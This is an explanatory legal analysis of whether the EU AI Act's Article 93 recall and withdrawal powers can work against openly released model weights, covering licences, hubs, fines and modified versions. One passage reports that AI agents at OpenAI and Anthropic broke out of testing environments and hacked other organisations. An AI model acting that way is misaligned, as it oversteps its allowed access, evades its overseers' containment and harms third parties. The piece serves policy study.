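# Can the EU AI Act's recall and withdrawal powers work against openly released model weights?

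## What Article 93 allows and what publishing model weights means

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. One part covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules, through a department called the AI Office. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a model's provider to restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it. The provider is the company or other body that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Whether this power can work against a model that anyone can download and copy is an open question, and little has been written about it.

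A trained model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers produced by training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or alter it by training it further. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on machines they control. Customers use a website or connect their software through an API (an interface by which one program calls another), and only the model's answers leave the provider's computers. The provider can therefore cut off one customer, one country or everybody. Anthropic did something like this in 2026, when it pulled a model under US export controls because of concerns about the model's cyber capabilities. In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, Bertuzzi (2026) mentions this episode among the pressures on the AI Office.

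The developer of an open-weight model uploads the model files to a hosting platform, such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download them. Downloaded copies run on the downloader's own hardware and need no connection to the developer. The developer can delete its download page, but it cannot disable the copies remotely. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones, so a recall order against a leading open-weight model could concern abilities that were at the frontier not long before.

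### The three kinds of measure

The first paragraph of Article 93 permits three kinds of request "where necessary and appropriate", according to the July 2026 consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page.

The Commission may ask a provider under point (a) to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the duties common to general-purpose models, such as technical documentation, a copyright policy and, for foreign providers, a representative in the EU. It may ask under point (b) for measures to mitigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Under point (c), it may ask the provider to limit the supply of the model in the EU ("restrict the making available on the market", in the Act's words), or to withdraw or recall it.

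Before the Commission can ask for mitigation under point (b), it must have evaluated the model under Article 92, and the evaluation must have produced a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. For the evaluation, the Commission may demand access to the model through an API, or to its source code, and may appoint independent experts. A 2026 implementing regulation, available on EUR-Lex, sets out how to select them. Point (c) is the harshest of the three, but its wording requires no evaluation, no finding of systemic risk and not even a breach of the Act.

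Commentators tend to read a condition into Article 93. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes it as a power for cases where the AI Office finds noncompliance or serious systemic risk, with withdrawal and recall reserved for the most extreme of these. The Commission would probably use it that way. On the text alone, though, the Commission could ask a developer to take down an open-weight model without testing it first, which would save time while people are still downloading the model.

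"Necessary and appropriate" is still a legal test, and a provider could take the Commission to court over it. The Court of Justice of the European Union can review all Commission decisions under the Act, according to Recital 169 of its preamble (reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* page). The developer of a widely copied model could argue that a recall is hard to call appropriate when it cannot bring anything back, though no court has yet had to decide this.

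The rest of Article 93 is about negotiation. Paragraph 2 lets the AI Office open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission requests a measure, but does not require it. If the provider of a model with systemic risk uses the dialogue to offer commitments to mitigate that risk, paragraph 3 allows the Commission to make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without a formal finding that it broke the rules.

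Others can press the Commission to use these powers. National market surveillance authorities may ask it to act, and companies that build on a model may complain to the AI Office. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts may issue a "qualified alert" by simple majority, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with an online guide to the Act.

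### A request backed by a fine

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures from a provider but does not expressly oblige the provider to comply. The Future of Life Institute derives that obligation from the broader duty in Article 53(3) to cooperate with the Commission. Article 101 matters more in practice, because it effectively turns the request into an order. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission may fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. The fine can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

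Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for ignoring a recall, ignoring a request for information and refusing access for an evaluation, which is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum for the last two, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but the Article contains no such tier. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion. The €15 million figure applies to any developer with a turnover below €500 million, and it could be many times the income of a small laboratory that gives its weights away.

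### A duty to try or a duty to succeed

Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, not for models. AI systems are finished applications, such as chatbots, which may contain a general-purpose model. In the amended text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* page, withdrawal is "any measure aiming to prevent" a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall applies once deployers (the people and organisations using the system for more than private purposes) already have it, and is "any measure aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use.

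Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do and leave open whether it works. This allows two readings for models. Both are inferences from the wording, and no court ruling supports either.

If the definitions carry over from systems to models, a recall request creates a duty to try. A developer that deletes its download page, asks other sites to remove their copies and tells every user it knows of to stop running the model would have complied, however many copies survive, because it has taken measures aiming at a recall. It would be odd for a court to read "recall" and "withdrawal" more strictly in Article 93 than in Article 3. The definitions also closely follow those in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which legislators wrote with ordinary goods in mind, and a recall of ordinary goods does not bring back every item. Article 101 also supports this reading, because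 a fine requires intention or negligence, and a developer that has done everything in its power can plausibly deny both.

On the other reading, the provider has a duty to succeed. The wording of point (c) is "withdraw or recall the model", with no mention of aiming. A lawyer for the Commission could argue that the legislators left models out of the recall definition on purpose, since the definition of "making available on the market", a few lines earlier in Article 3, covers both AI systems and general-purpose AI models. The lawyer could add that a model anyone can still run has not been recalled. This reading would suit the purpose of the power, which is presumably to end a risk.

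The developer of a popular open-weight model could never fulfil a duty to succeed, so a fine would punish a failure that the developer could not avoid by the time the request arrived. The Commission might reply that the developer was negligent in uploading the weights, knowing that it could not call them back. But uploading weights is lawful, and Article 101 penalises failure to comply with the measure, which the Commission requests only later. The duty to try therefore seems the better reading. The Commission could also avoid much of the dispute by listing the steps it wants in the request, so that taking them counts as compliance.

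The remaining verb in point (c), *restrict*, causes less difficulty because the definition of making available on the market does cover models. A request to restrict making available therefore has a settled meaning, which is that the provider must cut back its own supply. The developer of an open-weight model can do that as easily as any other provider.

### When an upload falls under the Act

The Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to a provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. "Placing on the market" means first making the model available in the EU. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge. Both definitions appear in *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.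 Recital 97 in the Act's preamble says that ways of placing a model on the market include direct downloads, APIs and physical copies. A company that uploads weights to a public platform open to users in the EU therefore places the model on the market, even if it never charges anyone.

The phrase about commercial activity is unclear in some cases. A student who posts a model as a hobby is probably outside it, and a university group may be. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) left several models out of their reference examples because non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research, and the Commission considered them unrepresentative of what should be in scope. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its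 enforcement on them.

Open-source developers get a partial exemption. They do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or provide information to companies building on the model, and developers outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. To qualify under the guidelines, developers must use a licence that meets certain conditions, publish the weights with information on the model's architecture and use, and not monetise the model. An open-weight model can therefore fall outside the exemption, for instance because its developer charges for it.

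The exemption ends once a model presents a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the Commission may designate other models on further criteria. The exemption relieves developers of transparency duties because publishing the weights and architecture already discloses a good deal. But publication doesn't address the model's risks in the same way, so above the threshold the developer of an open-weight model has the same duties as OpenAI, including model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity.

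Article 93 contains no exception for open-source models, whether they are above or below the systemic-risk threshold. Its wording would allow the Commission to request the withdrawal of a small open-weight model that presents no systemic risk, although the Commission would struggle to show that the request was necessary.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Providers' duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025, including many open-weight models still in use, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. It is unclear whether the extra time also protects these models from a recall request, since point (c), unlike point (a), does not depend on a breach of duty.

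The Commission first used its powers in late August 2026, when it sent out requests for information. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, and how they monitor its use after release. She said more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The question about theft is not relevant to a model whose weights have been published, because anyone can already download them.

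On 11 September 2026, a journalist asked Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier about incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Regnier answered that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to an AFP report quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Cornelißen considered it new for the Commission to raise recall in connection with actual incidents, but thought a recall unlikely. The AI Office says it prefers milder measures. On a question-and-answer page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and keeps the formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not enough.

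The case that has gone furthest involves OpenAI and Anthropic. During the summer, agents at both companies broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face. The companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and testing done before a model is on the market.

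Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. So as of 6 December 2026 the Commission had requested no Article 93 measure from either company, and there was no public report of one addressed to any other provider, open-weight or closed.

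## The case that an order fails once the weights are public

No developer of an open-weight model has yet had to answer a recall request, so the argument that such a request would fail has to rest on other evidence. That evidence consists of download counts, a model whose owner took it down voluntarily, privacy fines that an American company refused to pay, and a licence that shuts out Europeans. Most of it counts against recall, which aims to end existing use, but less of it counts against withdrawal, which aims only to stop further supply.

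### Copies the developer cannot reach

A company can recall a closed model by switching off its own servers, but recalling an open-weight model would require everyone who holds a copy to delete it. The developer does not know who these people are and cannot make them comply. Their copies sit on laptops, company servers and mirror sites, and others can circulate on peer-to-peer networks such as BitTorrent, where users send files directly to each other and there is no central page to take down. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the company cannot see the inputs or outputs of its open-weight Llama models once people have downloaded the weights. It would therefore struggle to tell whether anyone had obeyed a recall.

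The Chinese company Alibaba claims that its Qwen family of models has more than 3 billion downloads and more than 300,000 derivatives, meaning altered versions made by other people (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion downloads and 151,448 derivatives on its own platform for 2026, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. The lower figures are safer to use, though they leave out private deployments and other platforms, including Alibaba's own ModelScope.

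Even the lower figures overstate how many downloads a single order would concern. Qwen comprises more than 460 models, and a request under Article 93 would presumably cover one or a few of them. A single company may also account for many downloads, since its software may fetch the same files repeatedly. But eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face count covers only the first seven months of the year, an average of nearly 10 million downloads a day. At that rate, there would be about 135 million more downloads in the two weeks that the AI Office has to decide on a qualified alert from its scientific panel.

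Derivatives add to the difficulty because they are separate files, often under other names and on other people's accounts. The Hugging Face report, which Constellation Research quotes, gives a figure of roughly 180 to 210 new repositories (project pages) for Qwen derivatives per day. Many come from Unsloth, a community account that compresses models and prepares them for further training. Article 93 does not specify whether a request to recall "the model" covers altered versions of it. Even if it does, Alibaba could not delete them from other people's accounts.

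Copies of an open model tend to stay online after its developer withdraws it, as happened when Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, removed versions 2.0 and 2.1 from Hugging Face. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched the platform for references to the Act and found the company's explanation. It was partly tidying up its range and partly trying "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements for the EU AI Act". In a forum thread called *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, a user directed people looking for the model to mirrors, then built a working online version on Hugging Face itself. Hugging Face's *stable diffusion 2 1 base* page also has a third-party copy, with instructions for running it.

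This clean-up was voluntary, and nothing in the thread suggests that the owner tried to have the copies removed. A developer facing a fine would presumably try harder, and could ask Hugging Face, which hosted both the original and the mirrors, to take the mirrors down. Withdrawal also seems to have worked a little, since one person in the thread was willing to pay to host the model but did not know how. Less patient users probably moved on to something else.

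A withdrawal can slow a model's spread even if it cannot stop it, and it will do the most good in the first hours or days after release. Recall is harder because copies on private machines keep working whatever happens to the download page.

### Why a new licence does not reach old copies

Changing the licence would not help a developer regain control of most of the large Chinese models. eWeek reported that, of the 178 Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters (individual weights) that Hugging Face tracked in 2026, 59% used the Apache 2.0 licence and 22% the MIT licence, which is also permissive. The standard *Apache License 2.0* (2004), reproduced by SPDX, gives every recipient a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence to copy, alter and distribute the work. Recipients can lose their separate patent licence if they sue someone for patent infringement over the work, but no clause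 lets the developer end the copyright licence because it has changed its mind or because a regulator has asked it to.

Suppose Alibaba reissued Qwen3.8-27B, which it released under Apache 2.0, with new terms forbidding use in the EU. Those terms would bind only people who took the model under them. Anyone who already had it would keep the old permission and could pass the files on, with the old licence attached, to people who had never dealt with Alibaba. Alibaba would also be unable to use copyright takedown requests, its most convenient way to remove mirrors, because these normally apply to unauthorised copies and it authorised these copies in advance.

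But a licence is only a private permission. It determines what the copyright owner can object to, and a public authority can still prohibit what the owner has allowed. Apache 2.0 makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether it is appropriate to use or redistribute the work. If an EU authority has power over a website or a business that uses the model, the licence gives neither a defence. Irrevocability therefore binds only the developer. This is still a problem for the Commission, because it addresses requests under Article 93 to the developer.

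### Providers with nothing to lose in Europe

All of this assumes that the developer is willing to cooperate, but Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) argues in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* that some developers have no reason to. The argument builds on the "Brussels effect", the idea that companies around the world follow EU rules because losing the European market would cost them more than complying. A developer that gives its model away earns nothing from European downloads, so it loses nothing if they stop. If it also has no office in the EU, the authorities have no property to seize and no local business to pressure. Cerqueira Da Costa considers three leading Chinese model families, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, to be such cases.

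The article's precedent is Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. By Cerqueira Da Costa's count, five EU regulators have fined it a total of about €100 million under privacy law, and it has not paid the fines or deleted the data. Courts generally do not collect another country's administrative fines, so a company with no assets in Europe can leave them unpaid for years. The same could happen to a fine under Article 101.

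Clearview shows that a foreign company can defy EU regulators, but its case has little to do with open weights. It keeps its database on its own machines and could delete European faces if it chose to. Its case therefore bears on any provider outside the EU's reach, open or closed. Openness makes the problem worse in one respect, because a closed provider that sells subscriptions in Europe at least has those sales to lose. The argument has hardly any force against Mistral, a French developer, or Google, which earns a great deal in Europe. Where it does apply, withdrawal fails as well as recall, because a provider that ignores EU regulators will not even take down its own download page.

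Cerqueira Da Costa also reports that 97% of Chinese open models have permissive licences, only 12% disclose basic training data and 88% are accessible in the EU, but does not name the review behind these figures, so they deserve some caution. In Hugging Face's count, Apache and MIT licences together have a lower share, 81%, though that count covers only large models released in 2026. Cerqueira Da Costa also treats the poor disclosure as a sign that violations are already visible. This goes too far, because the Act requires only a summary of the training content, and providers of older models still have time to comply.

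The Act does have one way to reach foreign providers, which is to require them to appoint a representative established in the EU. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, trace this duty to the Act's aim of protecting people in the EU wherever a provider is based. The open-source exemption, for which *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) cites Articles 53 and 54, removes this duty unless the model presents a systemic risk. TNW reports that Alibaba wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models, so it may lose the exemption for some of them even if they present no systemic risk.

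The duty to appoint a representative binds open-weight providers in the cases where a recall is most likely, but it may not achieve much. A representative gives the AI Office a contact to answer its letters. Article 101 provides for fines on the provider rather than the representative, so the appointment does not give the Commission access to the provider's money. A company willing to ignore a recall request can also ignore the duty to appoint a representative.

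The better reply is that some developers have commercial interests in the EU. Alibaba, for example, does not fit Cerqueira Da Costa's description. It owns AliExpress, a shopping site with customers across the EU, and its cloud business is working with Siemens to build Qwen into the German company's industrial software, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. With so much to protect, Alibaba would have to take a fine based on worldwide turnover seriously. Yew and colleagues also expect AI companies to be reluctant to give up EU revenue, and predict that they will look for ways to keep it while escaping the Act's rules. In *The AI Kill Switch*, the Washington think tank CEPA expects Chinese developers who want access to Western markets to come under pressure to amend their licences. Amended licences could help with future models, but not with copies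 already released under Apache 2.0.

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, are harder to judge. Huxiu reports that European companies are moving some of their work to Chinese models, partly because of cost and partly because US export controls briefly cut off access to an Anthropic model. A company that runs open weights on its own hardware is protected against a foreign supplier cutting off access, which is also what a recall is supposed to do. Such a company may pay the developer nothing, which leaves the developer with little European revenue at risk.

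### Meta's exclusion of EU users

The closest thing to a trial of an EU-wide restriction is Meta's July 2024 announcement that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama model (one that handles images and other media as well as text) in the EU. In RightsTech's *Meta won’t release its multimodal Llama AI model in the EU* (2024), a spokesperson blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". This was Meta's own decision, although Cerqueira Da Costa describes it as a ban for breaching privacy law. Data protection authorities in 11 member states had objected to Meta's plan to train on users' posts, according to *Meta restricts multimodal models in the European Union due to privacy concerns*, and Meta had delayed collecting the data.

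The exclusion is in the acceptable use policy, which Meta's licence requires users to follow. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, reproduces the Llama 4 version. Under that policy, Meta grants no rights in multimodal models to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there. People who only use a product containing such a model are exempt. The policies for Llama 3.2 and 3.3 contain the same restriction.

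Even if everyone had obeyed the terms, these models would have stayed in use in the EU. Meta says that a company based outside the EU may let developers in its EU office work with the models, and may sell products containing them to European customers. An EU resident employed by such a company may use them at work but not for private purposes.

There is little evidence that Europeans obtained the weights in spite of the terms. Cerqueira Da Costa calls the restriction "trivially easy to circumvent" and points to Ollama, a service for downloading models and running them on one's own computer. This suggests that the weights were easy to get, but the article doesn't say how many EU users took them. There is also a little evidence that people tried to follow the terms. In ptrdvn's Hugging Face discussion *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, a user asked whether the restriction covered a particular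 Llama 3.3 model, and a member of Meta's team replied that the model was text-only. Businesses with lawyers probably take such terms more seriously than hobbyists do.

Meta's exclusion is weak evidence about recall, because Meta never tried to get anything back, and only slightly better evidence about withdrawal, because Meta kept supplying the models to the rest of the world. It is more useful as a warning about restrictions that stop at the EU's borders. Article 93 covers only supply in the EU, so a provider could argue that it had complied by blocking only European visitors from its download page. Anyone in the EU could then get the weights from a mirror, or through a connection that appears to come from another country.

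Meta has not applied the exclusion to all its newer models. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced a multimodal Meta model under Apache 2.0. The standard terms of that license do not exclude Europe, and they give Meta no way to add an exclusion to copies people already have.

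## The case that an order can still limit use in the EU

Regulators order recalls of ordinary products without expecting to get every unit back. Staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission told a workshop in 2017 that companies had refunded, repaired or replaced about 65% of recalled units overall, but only about 6% of those already in consumers' hands. Most of the units that companies dealt with were still in warehouses and shops. Recalling an open-weight model could likewise be worthwhile if it removed the model from the places where most people get or use it, even if private copies survived.

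The comparison with heater recalls makes model recalls look more effective than they are in one respect. Anyone with a surviving copy of a model can upload it again for everyone else, which isn't possible with an unreturned heater. The share of copies retrieved therefore matters less than whether most use depends on a few suppliers that an EU authority can reach.

### A recall on day 90

Suppose a company outside the EU trains a trillion-parameter model using 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations, above the systemic-risk threshold. It publishes the weights under Apache 2.0 and also sells access through a chatbot and an API. Ninety days later, the Commission requests a recall under Article 93(1)(c), and the company cooperates. No authority has tried any of these measures against a model, so the entries below are interpretations of the law.

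| Where the model is | Who could be ordered to do what | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own repository | The Commission can request that the provider delete the files (Article 93) | Use of copies already downloaded |
| Provider's paid service | The Commission can request that the provider switch it off (Article 93); the AI Office can also withdraw the chatbot if it breaks the Act (Articles 75 to 75c) | Rival services running the same weights |
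| Third-party model hub | No clear power over the weights; a national authority may be able to act against a working demo (market surveillance law) | Mirrors, unless the hub removes them voluntarily |
| EU cloud host | No clear power over rented servers; a national authority can order the host to withdraw its own chatbot if it breaks the Act (Article 79) | Private use of rented servers, and hosting outside the EU |
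| Company running its own copy | A national authority can order it to correct or withdraw an AI system that breaks the Act (Article 79) | Compliant use |
| Modified version | The Commission can request that the modifier recall it, but only if the modifier counts as a new provider (Article 93) | Almost all altered versions |
| Private user | Nobody, under the Act; criminal law covers some misuse | Personal use |

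The model's size helps the Commission limit its use in the EU. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about a terabyte, and running them requires a server with many high-end AI chips, so most people will use the model on somebody else's machines. Size helps less once others compress the model or train a smaller one on its answers.

### The provider's own channels

The company can delete its files and close its API within hours. Its chatbot is also an AI system, so the authorities can act against it as well as against the model. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The AI Office can order the withdrawal or recall of such a system. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company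 obeys certain orders, whereas Article 101 provides no daily penalty for models.

This route is slower, because the AI Office must find that the system breaks the Act and send the company its preliminary findings before deciding. Article 93(1)(c) has no such condition. In urgent cases, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows interim measures against a model's provider, including stopping supply of the model, if there is initial evidence of an infringement. The regulation also lets the Commission reopen closed proceedings if the measures it requested prove ineffective, so a provider that has deleted its files cannot be sure that its case will stay closed.

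Closing the paid service may limit use less than it seems to, because the irrevocable licence lets other companies sell access to the same weights, and the provider's customers may move to them.

### Hubs and cloud hosts

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer who uploads a model to somebody else's hub is the model's provider. The hub is not the provider, so Article 93 does not apply to it. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) considers what else a hub might be under the Act and finds no good fit. A "distributor" supplies AI systems, while hubs mostly supply models. Calling a hub a provider would give it duties that only a developer can fulfil. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project behind the paper, and both run model catalogues that stricter rules would affect, but the argument follows the Act's wording closely.

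Market surveillance law comes closer to filling the gap. Under Article 14(4) of Regulation 2019/1020, authorities can have content removed from a website, or access to it restricted, when nothing else would eliminate a serious risk. The Omnibus gives these powers to the AI Office, but only for the AI systems it supervises. The AI Act extends the 2019 regulation to AI systems without mentioning models, so bare weight files appear to fall outside it. A demo on the hub that lets visitors chat with the model is a system, and a national authority might be able to have it removed. However, the Act exempts AI systems released under open-source licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to its transparency rules.

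The remaining route is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under it, a host can become liable for illegal content if it knows about the content and fails to act. Article 9 of that Act sets out how hosts must respond to removal orders, but an authority needs a power from another law to issue one. The Commission would also have to show that a mirror of the recalled model is illegal content. The definition covers information connected with an unlawful activity, and a lawyer could argue that supplying a recalled model is such an activity. But a request under Article 93 of the AI Act is addressed to the model's provider. The person who uploaded the mirror has a valid licence and has not disobeyed any order, so the hub would probably win on the present wording.

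A hub with European customers might not want a dispute with the Commission and has reasons to cooperate with a written request. Removing the main mirrors would make the model harder to find. Meyers and colleagues point out that such platforms could also pass on news of serious incidents, vulnerabilities and updates. Deleting the whole project page would close that channel when users most need a warning, so it would be better to remove the files and leave a notice in their place.

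A cloud host that sells a chatbot built on the model is the provider of an AI system and is supervised by a national authority. One that only rents out servers may not know which models its customers run, and is no easier to reach with an order than a hub.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would go further and treat a company that puts its own name on somebody else's model as the model's provider. Article 93 would then apply to a host that sells another company's model as "HostGPT". They argue by analogy with a rule on high-risk AI systems, but the definition of a model provider is harder to satisfy because it requires the company to have developed the model or had it developed. They also accept that their rule would not cover a made-up name such as "UnicornGPT", so a company could easily avoid it.

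### Companies that build on the model

Thousands of companies may have built the model into their own products by day 90. As Hacker and Holweg explain, a company that integrates a model becomes the provider of a system, while the developer remains the provider of the model. The Commission therefore cannot send these companies an Article 93 request. National authorities supervise most of their systems, but the AI Office supervises those that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

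Article 79 lets a national authority order a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk and breaks the Act, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. But recalling a model does not make the systems built on it unlawful, so the authority would have to find something wrong with each system. The most demanding rules, those for high-risk systems, do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. A customer-service chatbot that tells people they are talking to a machine may not break any rule.

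Since 2 December 2026, the Omnibus has prohibited supplying AI systems that foreseeably generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material and lack reasonable safeguards. This gives authorities a new ground for withdrawal, which they could use against an image generator built on open weights. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council say that corrective measures should be reasonable given how the developer released the system, and cite open-source releases as an example. This passage concerns systems rather than models, but it supports reading recall as a duty to try, because it suggests that legislators did not expect developers to do the impossible.

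Coordination would also take time. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act against a system in its remit, the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will, which is longer than the model in the example has existed. The procedure is also unfinished, though the Commission has drafted rules on access to the case file and on limitation periods. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, published in November 2026, broadly supports the draft rules but asks for stronger protection for third parties that give the Commission information. Hubs and cloud hosts would be important sources in a case about open weights because they know more than the developer about who still uses a model.

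An integrator that sells its product in the EU can become the provider of the model itself, and the European Commission can then send it an Article 93 request. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens when the developer first supplied the model outside the EU and clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU, including the model's use in products meant for the EU market. Without that exclusion, the developer remains the provider.

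A developer that excludes the EU may therefore leave its European integrators responsible for the model. Meta's terms probably do not have this effect, because they do not fully exclude such products. The rule would also not help in the 90-day example, because the developer has already placed the model on the EU market, and nothing in the guidelines suggests that it could pass its role to its users by excluding the EU afterwards.

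### Modified versions

By day 90, other people will have compressed the model, trained it for special purposes and removed its safeguards. The guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must have used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For the model in the example, that threshold is 10^25 operations. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 operations.

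Hardly any modification comes close to meeting the rough test for when a modifier becomes a provider. Compressing a model or training it to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of the original computing power, and the Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test. Someone could therefore remove a model's safeguards without becoming a provider under this test, although the modified model might be more dangerous than the original.

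Hacker and Holweg propose to combine a computing threshold with an assessment of the new risks a modification creates. In their example, an organisation trains a model on hate speech. If only original developers had duties, nobody would have to assess the altered model. Their approach would bring more of the dangerous versions within Article 93, but it would make it harder for small developers to know whether the duties apply to them. The Commission may not need new rules to adopt something similar, since it describes the one-third test as indicative and the underlying standard already includes a significant change in systemic risk. The Commission would still have to find whoever modified the model, who may be known only by an anonymous account.

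### DeepSeek in Italy

Italy's action against DeepSeek was a privacy order, though it is sometimes called a ban. In *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, ordered two DeepSeek companies to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. It had asked the companies for information two days earlier. They replied that they had not entered the Italian market, that EU privacy law did not apply to them and that they had removed their app from Italian app stores.

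The Garante confirmed on 30 January that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores. But the website still worked, and existing users could log in. The app's removal therefore came before the order and was not caused by it. The episode does show that a foreign developer that denies being subject to EU law may still withdraw a consumer product within a day of receiving a letter.

The order did not mention model weights. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model under the MIT licence ten days earlier, and they stayed available on Hugging Face. The Garante never asked for their removal, so their continued availability does not mean the order failed. Privacy law gave the Garante little reason to ask, because someone who runs R1 on their own computer sends no personal data to DeepSeek. The case is good evidence that regulators can disrupt an app while the model behind it remains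 available, but it does not show what would happen if an authority acted against the weights.

### Lawful businesses and malicious users

A recall would mostly affect people who obey the law. A hospital or software company would probably stop using the model once its lawyers heard about the recall, even if no authority could order it to stop. It would then have to pay for a replacement and test it. A criminal would keep the model, or rent a server outside the EU to run it on.

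The strength of this objection depends on the risk. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm that results from a model's reach, and lawful businesses contribute to such harm when they use the model. If a model writes code with a subtle security flaw, the danger grows with every company that uses the code. The same is true of a model that gives bad medical advice through popular apps. Getting the largest hosts and software companies to drop the model would prevent much of this harm, even if every hobbyist kept a copy.

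Other risks can arise from a single copy of the weights. If a model could give a small group the help it lacked to build a biological weapon, stopping most European companies from using the model would do little to reduce that risk. The group could have downloaded the weights on the day they were released, and a recall 90 days later would come too late.

Fraud, sexual deepfakes and simple hacking fall between these cases. Many offenders have little skill and no suitable hardware, so they depend on cheap apps and hosted services. Removing those services and apps would stop some offenders and slow others, although determined ones would find a service elsewhere. The benefit would probably be greatest for very large models, which few people can run at home.

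The Commission could reduce the burden on lawful users by giving the provider time to help its customers switch, or by first asking it to restrict the most harmful services. It would have good reason to, because a request must be "necessary and appropriate". A recall on day 90 would be easier to justify if the risk grows with commercial use than if a single surviving copy is enough to cause it.

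## The case for acting before release, and the objections of open-source advocates

If one surviving copy of a model is enough to cause serious harm, the time to act is before the developer uploads the weights. According to Recital 112 in the Act's preamble, early contact with the AI Office is especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, because compliance may be harder to achieve after release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that developers should demonstrate safety before they publish.

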